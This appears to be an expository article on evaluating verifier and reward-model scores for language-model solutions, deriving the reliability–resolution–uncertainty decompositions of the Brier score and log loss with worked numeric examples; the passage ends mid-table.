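# Splitting the Brier score and log loss of verifier scores into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

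## What does a verifier's score predict, and how is the prediction graded?

A verifier is a model that scores solutions to mathematics or coding problems. The solutions usually come from a second model, the generator, which is a language model that can write many different attempts at the same problem. One can read a verifier's score between 0 and 1 as the probability that a solution is correct, or that an unfinished solution will end correctly. The Brier score and the log loss are standard measures of how good such probabilities are. Each splits into three parts: reliability (how far the stated probabilities lie from observed frequencies), resolution (how far the scores separate likely from unlikely successes), and uncertainty (how uncertain the outcomes were to begin with).

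Verifiers are useful because a generator that fails on one attempt often succeeds on another, and because judging a solution is generally easier than writing one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) established the standard approach in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a verifier on the labels. At test time they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have. Researchers now call this procedure best-of-N, where N is the number of sampled solutions.

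### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model takes a problem and a finished solution and returns one score. A process reward model scores each step based on the prefix, which is the problem and the solution steps written so far.

A verifier's score for a finished solution predicts a label of 0 or 1, which a checker assigns. In mathematics, the checker is usually a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer. In coding, it is a set of unit tests. In *SWE-RM*, for example, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) labelled attempts to repair real software by running tests for the fault in question.

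Checkers make mistakes. A solution can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues knew that their labels counted such solutions as correct. Unit tests have their own trouble: Shum and colleagues point out that tests from real code repositories are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the fault. So an outcome reward model strictly predicts whether the checker will accept a solution, and a verifier with a perfect grade would reproduce the checker's errors along with everything else. (Terminology varies here. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) reserves the word "verifier" for the checker and calls the scoring model a reward model.)

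The name "process reward model" covers two different predictions. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked human annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, so their process model predicted whether the steps so far were correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did much the same on a larger scale, with 800,000 human labels on single steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human judgement with a forecast, defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

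A step can be correct without leading to a correct answer, since a weak generator may go wrong later, and a strong generator may recover from an incorrect step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that only a model of step correctness is really a process reward model and that the forecasting kind is a "value model". Other researchers still call forecasting models process reward models. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, define a process reward model as an estimate of the probability that a given generator completes a given prefix correctly, which is the relevant definition for grading probabilities. Researchers estimate this probability, the prefix's success probability, by sampling completions and counting the correct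 ones.

A success probability is defined only for a particular generator. The same half-written solution might succeed nine times in ten with a strong generator and three times in ten with a weak one, so no single score can be right for both. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) stress in *Know What You Don't Know* that even an ideal verifier usually has to give a score between 0 and 1, because the rest of the solution does not exist yet.

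### How a model produces a score between 0 and 1

The older method puts a small classifier on top of a language model. The classifier outputs an unbounded number z, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps it to a number between 0 and 1.

The other method uses the model's ordinary ability to predict text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a solution and take the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Shum and colleagues use the relative probability of two answers instead:

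score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model assigns probability 0.60 to YES, 0.15 to NO and the rest to other words, the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This is the sigmoid again, with z equal to the log probability of YES minus that of NO, so the two methods are more similar than they seem.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so comparing finished solutions requires combining each solution's scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that one more step is correct. It makes much less sense if the scores are success probabilities. Five consecutive prefixes with a success probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.59, although the solution's success probability after the fifth step is still 0.9.

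None of these recipes guarantees that a score of 0.8 goes with success in eight cases out of ten. The sigmoid puts the score between 0 and 1, but only checking it against outcomes can show whether it behaves like a probability.

### Calibration and discrimination

A verifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives ten solutions a score of 0.7 and seven of them are correct, it is calibrated at that score. Shum and colleagues give an example of poor calibration, a score of 0.9 on solutions that are correct only 60% of the time.

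Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct from incorrect solutions, regardless of the scores' scale. Suppose two correct solutions score 0.12 and 0.11 and two incorrect ones score 0.10 and 0.09. These scores rank the solutions perfectly, but they are very poor probabilities because they give the correct solutions only a 12% and an 11% chance of being correct.

Discrimination and calibration can also change separately in practice. Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on the same amount of data but varied the mix of successful and failed attempts. On one generator's solutions, going from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures reduced AUROC only slightly, from 0.805 to 0.778, but raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349. Results for the ratios in between did not follow a smooth trend, so they don't support a general rule about the effect of the ratio.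 But the mix of training labels can clearly shift the scale of the scores without changing their order much.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Solutions are sorted into bins by score, and ECE is the average absolute gap between a bin's mean score and its share of correct solutions, with each bin weighted by its size. The number of bins is up to the evaluator, and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses 12 of equal width. Park and colleagues point out that a verifier can get an ECE of zero without distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, by giving every solution a score equal to the overall share of correct solutions (the base rate). All its predictions then fall into one bin, where the mean score equals the share of correct solutions.

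The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explained to radiologists that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For verifiers, it is the chance that a random correct solution scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. If the correct solutions score 0.9 and 0.4 and the incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.2, the correct solution scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Pure guessing gives 0.5. Halving every score would not change AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

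Best-of-N accuracy, the share of problems on which the top-scoring solution is correct, also uses only the order of the scores. It measures what many users want from a verifier, and Lightman and colleagues used it to evaluate theirs, which picked a correct solution on 78.2% of a set of competition problems. But it depends on the generator as much as on the verifier, and it changes with N. In the GSM8K experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then began to fall, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

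Two verifiers can also improve a model by almost the same amount while differing in AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE). Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers whose selections improved a coding model by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Their AUROCs differed by 0.095, and one had about a third of the other's ECE.

### The Brier score and the log loss

Unlike AUROC and ECE, the Brier score and the log loss give each prediction its own penalty and then average. Write p for the score and y for the outcome, 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. The penalties are:

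Brier score: (p − y)²

Log loss: −ln(p) if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

Lower is better for both. Take a correct solution with a score of 0.8 and an incorrect one with a score of 0.4:

Brier score = (0.2² + 0.4²)/2 = (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.10

Log loss = (−ln 0.8 − ln 0.6)/2 = (0.223 + 0.511)/2 = 0.367

The Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the log loss has no upper limit. In their work on generative verifiers, Zhang and colleagues show an example where a conventional verifier gave a score of 0.999 to a solution that did not account for the word "each" in the problem and had the wrong answer. The Brier score for that prediction is 0.998, close to the maximum. The log loss is 6.9, ten times the 0.69 that a score of 0.5 would have produced.

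Many verifiers are already trained with the log loss, under the name binary cross-entropy. Brier (1950) proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters were tempted to "hedge" by issuing whatever forecast would score well instead of the one they believed. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19, while a flat forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. Brier added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the scores, so in the modern form they are 0.095 and 0.21.

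### Why honest probabilities get the best grade

The Brier score discourages hedging because it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and as strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work reverses the sign and treats scores as losses.

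The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose a verifier gives the score p to a group of solutions, and a share q of them is correct. The average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The score p appears only in the first term on the right, which reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. For the log loss, the slope of the average penalty with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). This slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the average penalty is again smallest only at p = q, and both rules are therefore strictly proper.

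Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. One example is the absolute difference between p and y, without the square. If 60% of solutions are correct, a score of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 under this rule, while a score of 1 has an average loss of only 0.40, so the rule favors exaggerated scores. Under the Brier score, the average losses are 0.24 for a score of 0.6 and 0.40 for a score of 1, so the score that matches the true rate has the lower loss.

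A proper scoring rule's expected loss is lowest when the verifier predicts the true probability of success, but training may not reach that minimum. Park and colleagues found that even the best process reward models often overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker generators and for problems unlike those in the training data.

### What one total hides

When a verifier gets a bad grade, it is hard to tell why from the total alone. For example, two verifiers might score the same 100 solutions, 80 of which are correct. The first gives every solution 0.8. The second gives correct solutions 0.6 and incorrect ones 0.4.

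| | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every solution | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 if correct, 0.4 if incorrect | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 1 |

The two verifiers have identical Brier scores and nearly identical log losses, even though the first is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between solutions. The second never ranks an incorrect solution above a correct one, but its probabilities are far too cautious.

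The Brier score also depends on the test set. If only 50 of the 100 solutions were correct and the first verifier gave them all 0.5, it would still be perfectly calibrated and unable to tell one solution from another, but its Brier score would rise from 0.16 to 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of cases mix the forecaster's skill with the predictability of the events. A developer who sees a Brier score rise to 0.25 on a new benchmark can't tell from that number whether the verifier's scores have become miscalibrated, the verifier no longer distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones, or the outcomes are harder to predict.

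## How does the Brier score split into three terms?

The three parts of the Brier score combine as follows:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

This is the Murphy decomposition. Reliability is a mean squared gap, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the variation in observed frequency from one score to another. It is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. The identity is exact as long as every solution in a group has the same score.

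### The derivation

Solutions with the same score form a group. Group k has score pₖ and contains a share wₖ of all solutions, and a share qₖ of the solutions in the group are correct. The base rate b is the weighted average of the qₖ, b = Σ wₖqₖ.

The average penalty in group k is

qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ

Adding and subtracting qₖ² turns the right-hand side into a perfect square and a remainder:

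(pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ²) + (qₖ − qₖ²) = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

This is the same identity that makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Averaging it over all the groups gives

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² + Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ)

The first sum is reliability. The second is the average variance of the outcomes within a group, because an outcome that is 1 with frequency q and 0 otherwise has variance q(1 − q). The second sum is zero only if every group is entirely correct or entirely incorrect.

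The last step uses the law of total variance, by which the variance of all outcomes equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between group averages:

b(1 − b) = Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ) + Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)²

To check this, expand both sums on the right. The first is b − Σ wₖqₖ² and the second is Σ wₖqₖ² − b², so together they come to b − b². Solving for the within-group variance and substituting it into the previous formula gives the three terms:

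Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) takes the same steps and also interprets resolution as the variance the scores would have if each one equaled the observed frequency in its group.

### An example with 1,000 solutions

Suppose a verifier uses only three scores. It gives 0.9 to 400 solutions, 0.6 to 300 and 0.2 to the other 300.

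| Score | Solutions | Correct | Observed frequency | Part of reliability | Part of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0.4 × 0.20² = 0.0160 | 0.4 × 0.24² = 0.0230 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0030 | 0.3 × 0.04² = 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0030 | 0.3 × 0.36² = 0.0389 |
| All | 1,000 | 460 | 0.46 | 0.0220 | 0.0624 |

The base rate is 0.46, so uncertainty is 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.2484, and the Brier score is

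0.0220 − 0.0624 + 0.2484 = 0.2080

The direct calculation needs no groups, only the penalty for each solution:

| Score | Penalties of correct solutions | Penalties of incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 280 × 0.01 = 2.8 | 120 × 0.81 = 97.2 |
| 0.6 | 150 × 0.16 = 24.0 | 150 × 0.36 = 54.0 |
| 0.2 | 30 × 0.64 = 19.2 | 270 × 0.04 = 10.8 |

The penalties add up to 208, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.2080 again.

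Almost three quarters of the reliability term comes from the solutions with a score of 0.9, only 70% of which are correct. Most of the resolution comes from the 300 solutions at the low end of the scale, nearly all of which are wrong. The middle group adds almost nothing to resolution because its frequency of 0.50 is close to the base rate. The verifier is overconfident in all three groups, but the reliability term would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts, because the differences between score and frequency are squared.

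### From Brier to Murphy

In 1950, Brier saw the need for more than one measure but did not split the score. Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are. One also has to know how often the forecaster uses each category, and the most useful forecasts are generally the extreme ones.

The meteorologist Frederick Sanders published the two-term version in 1963, splitting the score into reliability and the average within-group variance. The forecaster influences the second term by deciding which cases go into which group. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, a review of these methods for psychologists, points out that the term nevertheless looks independent of the forecaster, because its formula contains only outcomes. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided Sanders's second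 term into uncertainty, which the forecaster cannot change, and resolution, which depends on how the forecaster sorts the cases.

The name "resolution" can be confusing because Sanders used it for the within-group variance, which should be low, while Murphy's resolution should be high. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) calls the within-group variance "sharpness". Statisticians now often call Murphy's reliability and resolution "miscalibration" and "discrimination", as in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026).

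### The terms as differences between three forecasts

Murphy's original derivation was long and partly geometrical. A much shorter one comes from Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. It compares the Brier scores of three forecasts for the same cases:

- the issued forecast, which here is the verifier's own score
- the recalibrated forecast, which replaces each score with the observed frequency in its group
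- the constant forecast, which gives every case the base rate

Write B for the Brier score of each. Then

B(issued) = [B(issued) − B(recalibrated)] − [B(constant) − B(recalibrated)] + B(constant)

This equation is true because everything on the right except B(issued) cancels. Siegert proved that the two brackets and the last term are exactly Murphy's reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

In the example, recalibration changes 0.9 to 0.7, 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.1. The recalibrated forecast has a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.1860. The constant forecast of 0.46 scores 0.2484. So reliability is 0.2080 − 0.1860 = 0.0220, and resolution is 0.2484 − 0.1860 = 0.0624.

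These differences have a practical meaning. Reliability is the improvement available from relabelling the scores while leaving the groups alone. Resolution is the improvement that the relabelled scores offer over knowing only the base rate. No relabelling can bring this verifier below 0.1860 on these solutions. Any further gain would have to come from sorting them better. (The observed frequencies are themselves estimates, and with few solutions per group chance tends to inflate both terms.)

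### Limiting cases

The extremes are easiest to see with the same 1,000 solutions and four simpler verifiers.

| Verifier | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.2484 | 0.2484 |
| Always 0.60 | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.2484 | 0.2680 |
| 1 if correct, 0 if incorrect | 0 | 0.2484 | 0.2484 | 0 |
| 0 if correct, 1 if incorrect | 1 | 0.2484 | 0.2484 | 1 |

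Always forecasting the base rate b gives zero reliability error, as well as an ECE of zero. Resolution is also zero, because all the forecasts fall into one group, whose frequency is the base rate. Any other constant forecast c adds a reliability error of (c − b)². For Brier's ten rain forecasts, always forecasting the base rate of 30% would have scored 0.21, while always forecasting 20% would have scored 0.22. The difference is (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01. Yates notes that meteorologists describe the base-rate forecaster as having "no skill", but that getting the base rate right takes some knowledge. A banker would make a much better constant forecast of loan defaults than a layperson.

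A perfect verifier has resolution equal to uncertainty, so the two cancel and the Brier score is zero. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, because uncertainty minus resolution is the within-group variance, which cannot be negative.

The verifier in the last row of the table is certain and always wrong. It has the worst possible Brier score, but its resolution is as high as a perfect verifier's. The formula for resolution uses the observed frequencies of the groups but not their scores, so resolution is the same whether high scores go with success or with failure. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) makes the same observation about classifiers in general. The error appears entirely in the reliability term, and recalibration would produce a perfect verifier here by swapping 0 and 1.

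Resolution can be perfect even when higher scores do not consistently mean a higher chance of success. Yates imagines a stock analyst who gives even-numbered tenths (0, 0.2 and so on) to days on which the market rises and odd-numbered tenths to all other days. This analyst has perfect resolution. Similarly, if a verifier gives every incorrect solution 0.5, half of the correct ones 0.3 and the other half 0.7, its resolution is at the maximum but its AUROC is only 0.5. Resolution and AUROC are different quantities, though they usually agree about verifiers whose scores rise with the chance of success.

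The split also distinguishes the two verifiers that both had a Brier score of 0.16 on 100 solutions, 80 of them correct. The one that always gave 0.8 has zero reliability error and zero resolution. The one that gave 0.6 to correct solutions and 0.4 to incorrect ones has a reliability error of 0.16 and a resolution of 0.16.

Such differences occur in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of measuring a language model's confidence and found expected calibration errors of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Yet the signal based on the model's behavior had more than double the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words. The pooled comparison used different sets of questions for different signals, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

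### Why raw scores from different benchmarks are not comparable

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when half of the solutions are correct, and falls to 0.09 when 10% or 90% are. A verifier can therefore get a low Brier score on a benchmark that is very easy or very hard for the generator, even if its scores don't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

In Yates's example, two diagnosticians assess different groups of patients. Diagnostician A has a better Brier score (0.13) than Diagnostician B (0.23), but only 10% of A's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of B's. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.09 for A's patients and 0.2475 for B's, so A did worse than that constant forecast and B did better.

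The problem disappears when all the verifiers in a comparison score the same solutions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) split the Brier scores of language models' assessments of their own work. It left uncertainty out of its comparisons because, for a given model and set of tasks, uncertainty was the same for every kind of assessment.

For comparisons across benchmarks, the usual remedy is the Brier skill score, which measures improvement relative to the constant forecast:

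skill = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

Skill is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for the base-rate forecast. In the 1,000-solution example, skill is 1 − 0.2080/0.2484 = 0.16, and perfect recalibration would raise it to 0.25. Diagnostician A has a skill of −0.44 and Diagnostician B has a skill of 0.07.

The second form of the formula shows that a verifier beats the constant forecast only if its resolution is larger than its reliability error. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) found that some methods for attaching confidence scores to a model's output beat the constant forecast and others did not. A language model used as a judge beat it, with a Brier score of 0.15, because the judge's resolution exceeded its small reliability error. Some other methods had higher resolution than the judge, but their large reliability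 errors accounted for their Brier scores.

Skill can also be strongly negative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometric analysis and stated the probability that it would resolve each one. The stated probabilities averaged 0.617, but the model resolved only 9 of 87. Its Brier score was 0.351, which the study notes is worse than the 0.25 from saying 0.5 every time. Forecasting the base rate every time would score 0.093, so skill is about −2.8. Since resolution cannot be negative, the reliability error must be at least 0.351 − 0.093 = 0.258. The forecasts still contained information about which conjectures the model could resolve, as the AUROC was 0.714.

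*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on questions from prediction markets, reports both the Brier score and the skill score. It also says that the best human forecasters typically have Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.20. That range is a weak basis for comparison because it comes from other questions, whose base rates may have been different.

### What the skill score does not fix

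The skill score still depends on the base rate, even though it is divided by uncertainty. Suppose we run the verifier from the 1,000-solution example on other benchmarks, where the share of correct solutions differs but the score distributions for correct and incorrect solutions stay the same. For instance, the verifier still gives 0.9 to 61% of correct solutions and 22% of incorrect ones. Its AUROC therefore stays at 0.77.

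| Base rate | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.1247 | 0.0247 | 0.1600 | 0.2600 | −0.63 |
| 0.46 | 0.0220 | 0.0624 | 0.2484 | 0.2080 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.0192 | 0.0392 | 0.1600 | 0.1400 | 0.13 |

The Brier scores lie on a straight line because this verifier's average penalty is 0.10 for a correct solution and 0.30 for an incorrect one, so its Brier score at accuracy b is 0.30 − 0.20b. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) proves more generally that the Brier score is linear in accuracy if the mean and variance of the verifier's scores stay fixed among correct answers and among incorrect ones.

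Uncertainty is the same at base rates of 0.20 and 0.80, but the Brier scores differ by 0.12, mostly because reliability differs. Of the solutions with a score of 0.9, only 41% are correct at the lower base rate, compared with 92% at the higher one. Calibration therefore depends on the mix of solutions as well as the verifier. A skill score of −0.63 on a hard benchmark shows that the probabilities are bad there, but it doesn't show that the verifier has become worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares the terms only within each dataset because class proportions differ between datasets.

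A skill score near zero can also mislead. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that even perfect predictions score close to the constant forecast if the true probabilities are all close to the base rate. For example, if half of a set of unfinished solutions have a success probability of 0.45 and the other half 0.55, a verifier that outputs exactly these probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.2475, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast. Its skill score is only 0.01, although no verifier could do better without knowing how the solutions will continue.

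Siegert argues that the base rate is often a poor reference forecast, and that the reference should be whatever forecast people would use if the new one were unavailable. For a new verifier, that might be the old verifier.

### Continuous scores and the within-bin terms

Most verifiers give more than three distinct scores. If the scores are continuous, nearly every solution has a unique score, and grouping by exact score no longer works. When each group contains one solution, its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and resolution equals uncertainty for any verifier. Evaluators therefore bin the scores, as they do for ECE, and use each bin's mean score in the formula for reliability.

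After binning, the three terms generally no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − C

Here V is the average variance of the scores within a bin, and C is twice the average covariance between scores and outcomes within a bin. Both are zero if the scores in each bin are identical. Otherwise, V raises the Brier score, and C lowers it if higher scores in a bin go with more successes.

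The 1,000 solutions can illustrate this with one change. Suppose the 400 solutions in the top group do not all score 0.9. Instead, 200 score 0.95, of which 160 are correct, and 200 score 0.85, of which 120 are correct. The bin's mean score is still 0.9 and its frequency still 0.70, so the three terms still come to 0.2080. But the verifier now separates better from worse solutions inside the bin, and its true Brier score is 0.2050. The extra terms account for the difference:

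V = 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.001

C = 2 × 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.004

0.2080 + 0.001 − 0.004 = 0.2050

If the frequencies in the two halves were the other way around, C would be −0.004 and the Brier score would be 0.2130.

Two common methods add the residual to another term so that the Brier score is again a sum of three terms. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution, arguing that a one-to-one relabelling of the scores could not easily remove it. Siegert's method, which uses score differences, includes it in reliability.

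| Method | Reliability | Resolution | Sum with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned, residual left out | 0.0220 | 0.0624 | 0.2080 |
| Binned, residual in resolution | 0.0220 | 0.0654 | 0.2050 |
| Binned, residual in reliability | 0.0190 | 0.0624 | 0.2050 |
| Each score in its own group | 0.0230 | 0.0664 | 0.2050 |

The differences are small here but can be substantial with wide bins. Stephenson and colleagues examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific sea surface would be warmer than normal. With only a few bins, the sum of the three terms exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25%.

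A small residual does not prove that the bins are narrow enough, because the two extra terms can nearly cancel. In Siegert's example of 27 yearly forecasts of European summer temperatures in five bins, those terms were 0.00286 and 0.00293, but the three-term sum was off by only 0.00007.

Recent work on language models still uses binned terms. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins and states that its three terms differ from the reported Brier score by the spread within the bins. A reader therefore cannot recover the exact Brier score from the three terms alone.

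*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* uses isotonic regression instead of fixed bins to produce the recalibrated forecast. This method merges neighbouring scores wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the score rises, so the data determine the groups. The terms are then score differences, as in Siegert's derivation, and add up exactly. Because the recalibrated frequency cannot fall as the score rises, the best fit for the verifier that is certain and always wrong is a flat line at the base rate. Its resolution drops from 0.2484 to zero, and its reliability error from 1 to 0.7516.

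## How does the log loss split, and when does it disagree with the Brier score?

The log loss splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, as do the Brier score and every other strictly proper scoring rule. Bröcker (2008) proved this in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* for outcomes with any finite number of categories. DeGroot and Fienberg had published a similar result in 1982 for outcomes with two categories, which is enough for verifier scores.

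### The general split

Write S(p, q) for the average penalty on a group of solutions that all have score p, when a share q of them is correct. Two quantities follow from it:

- The entropy e(q) = S(q, q) is the average penalty when the score matches the observed frequency. It is above zero whenever the group contains both correct and incorrect solutions.
- The divergence d(p, q) = S(p, q) − S(q, q) is the extra penalty for stating p when the frequency is q. Under a strictly proper rule it is zero if p = q and positive otherwise.

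The average penalty in group k is therefore e(qₖ) + d(pₖ, qₖ), and the average over all groups is

score = Σ wₖe(qₖ) + Σ wₖd(pₖ, qₖ)

The sum of divergences is reliability. To split the sum of entropies, consider the constant forecast b. Its average penalty over all solutions is e(b). Calculated group by group, the same penalty is Σ wₖe(qₖ) + Σ wₖd(b, qₖ). Setting the two expressions equal and substituting gives

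score = Σ wₖd(pₖ, qₖ) − Σ wₖd(b, qₖ) + e(b)

This is again reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Only the entropy and the divergence change from one scoring rule to another:

| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy e(q) | q(1 − q) | −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) |
| Divergence d(p, q) | (p − q)² | q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) |

The Brier column gives back Murphy's formula.

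### The terms of the log loss

The uncertainty term is the Shannon entropy of the base rate. If the penalty −ln(p) measures how surprising an outcome is, this entropy is the average surprise for someone who knows only the base rate. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or one bit.

Resolution is the average amount by which learning a solution's score reduces that uncertainty. This is the mutual information between score and outcome. Hughes and Burnett (2017), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Disease Forecasts*, credit this interpretation to *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition*, which introduced the log-loss terms to weather forecasting.

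Reliability is the average extra log loss from using the stated probability instead of the observed frequency. The divergence in the log-loss column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from observed frequency to stated probability. Unlike a squared gap, it depends on the direction of the error. If 70% of a group is correct, a score of 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.154 nats and a score of 0.5 gives 0.082, although both are off by 0.2.

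### The 1,000 solutions in nats

For the verifier that gives 1,000 solutions scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the terms are:

| Score | Observed frequency | Part of reliability | Part of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.4 × 0.1537 = 0.0615 | 0.4 × 0.1176 = 0.0470 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.3 × 0.0204 = 0.0061 | 0.3 × 0.0032 = 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.0367 = 0.0110 | 0.3 × 0.3071 = 0.0921 |
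| All | 0.46 | 0.0786 | 0.1401 |

Uncertainty is 0.6899, so the log loss is

0.0786 − 0.1401 + 0.6899 = 0.6284

These numbers are not directly comparable with the Brier terms, because the scales differ. Dividing by uncertainty makes the comparison easier.

| Share of uncertainty | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 9% | 11% |
| Resolution | 25% | 20% |
| Skill | 16% | 9% |

The verifier looks worse under the log loss on both counts. Reliability takes a larger share because the log loss penalizes the same gap more heavily near 0 or 1. The groups at 0.6 and 0.2 both miss by 0.1, so the Brier score penalizes them equally, but their log-loss divergences are 0.020 and 0.037.

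Resolution is a smaller share of uncertainty under the log loss because moderate differences between groups count for less. When a group's frequency is near the base rate of 0.46, its contribution to that share is about 0.72 times what it is under the Brier score. At this base rate, a group contributes more under the log loss only when its frequency is below about 0.01.

Hughes and Burnett give a real example, a crop disease forecast with two risk levels. The observed frequencies were 0.058 and 0.609 on the data used to build it, and 3 in 12 and 14 in 17 on new data. Resolution barely changed, from 0.177 to 0.172 nats, but using the old frequencies as forecasts for the new data added a reliability error of 0.144. The log loss on the new data was 0.650, not much better than the 0.678 from always forecasting the new base rate. Without the reliability error it would have been 0.506. A verifier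 moved to a new benchmark can lose calibration in the same way.

### One certain error, and the effect of clipping

If one of the incorrect solutions with a score of 0.9 had scored exactly 1, the Brier score would rise from 0.2080 to 0.2082, but the log loss would become infinite, because −ln(0) is infinite. The reliability term would be infinite, since uncertainty is finite and resolution cannot exceed it.

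Binning can hide an infinite log loss. If an evaluator puts this solution in a bin with the other 399 from the top group, the bin's mean score is 0.90025 and the three binned terms add up to about 0.629.

Software usually avoids the infinity by clipping, which moves scores of 0 and 1 to a small distance from the end of the scale. The result then depends on that distance:

| Distance from 0 and 1 | Penalty for the error | Log loss | Errors needed to do worse than the constant forecast |
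|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.6330 | 14 |
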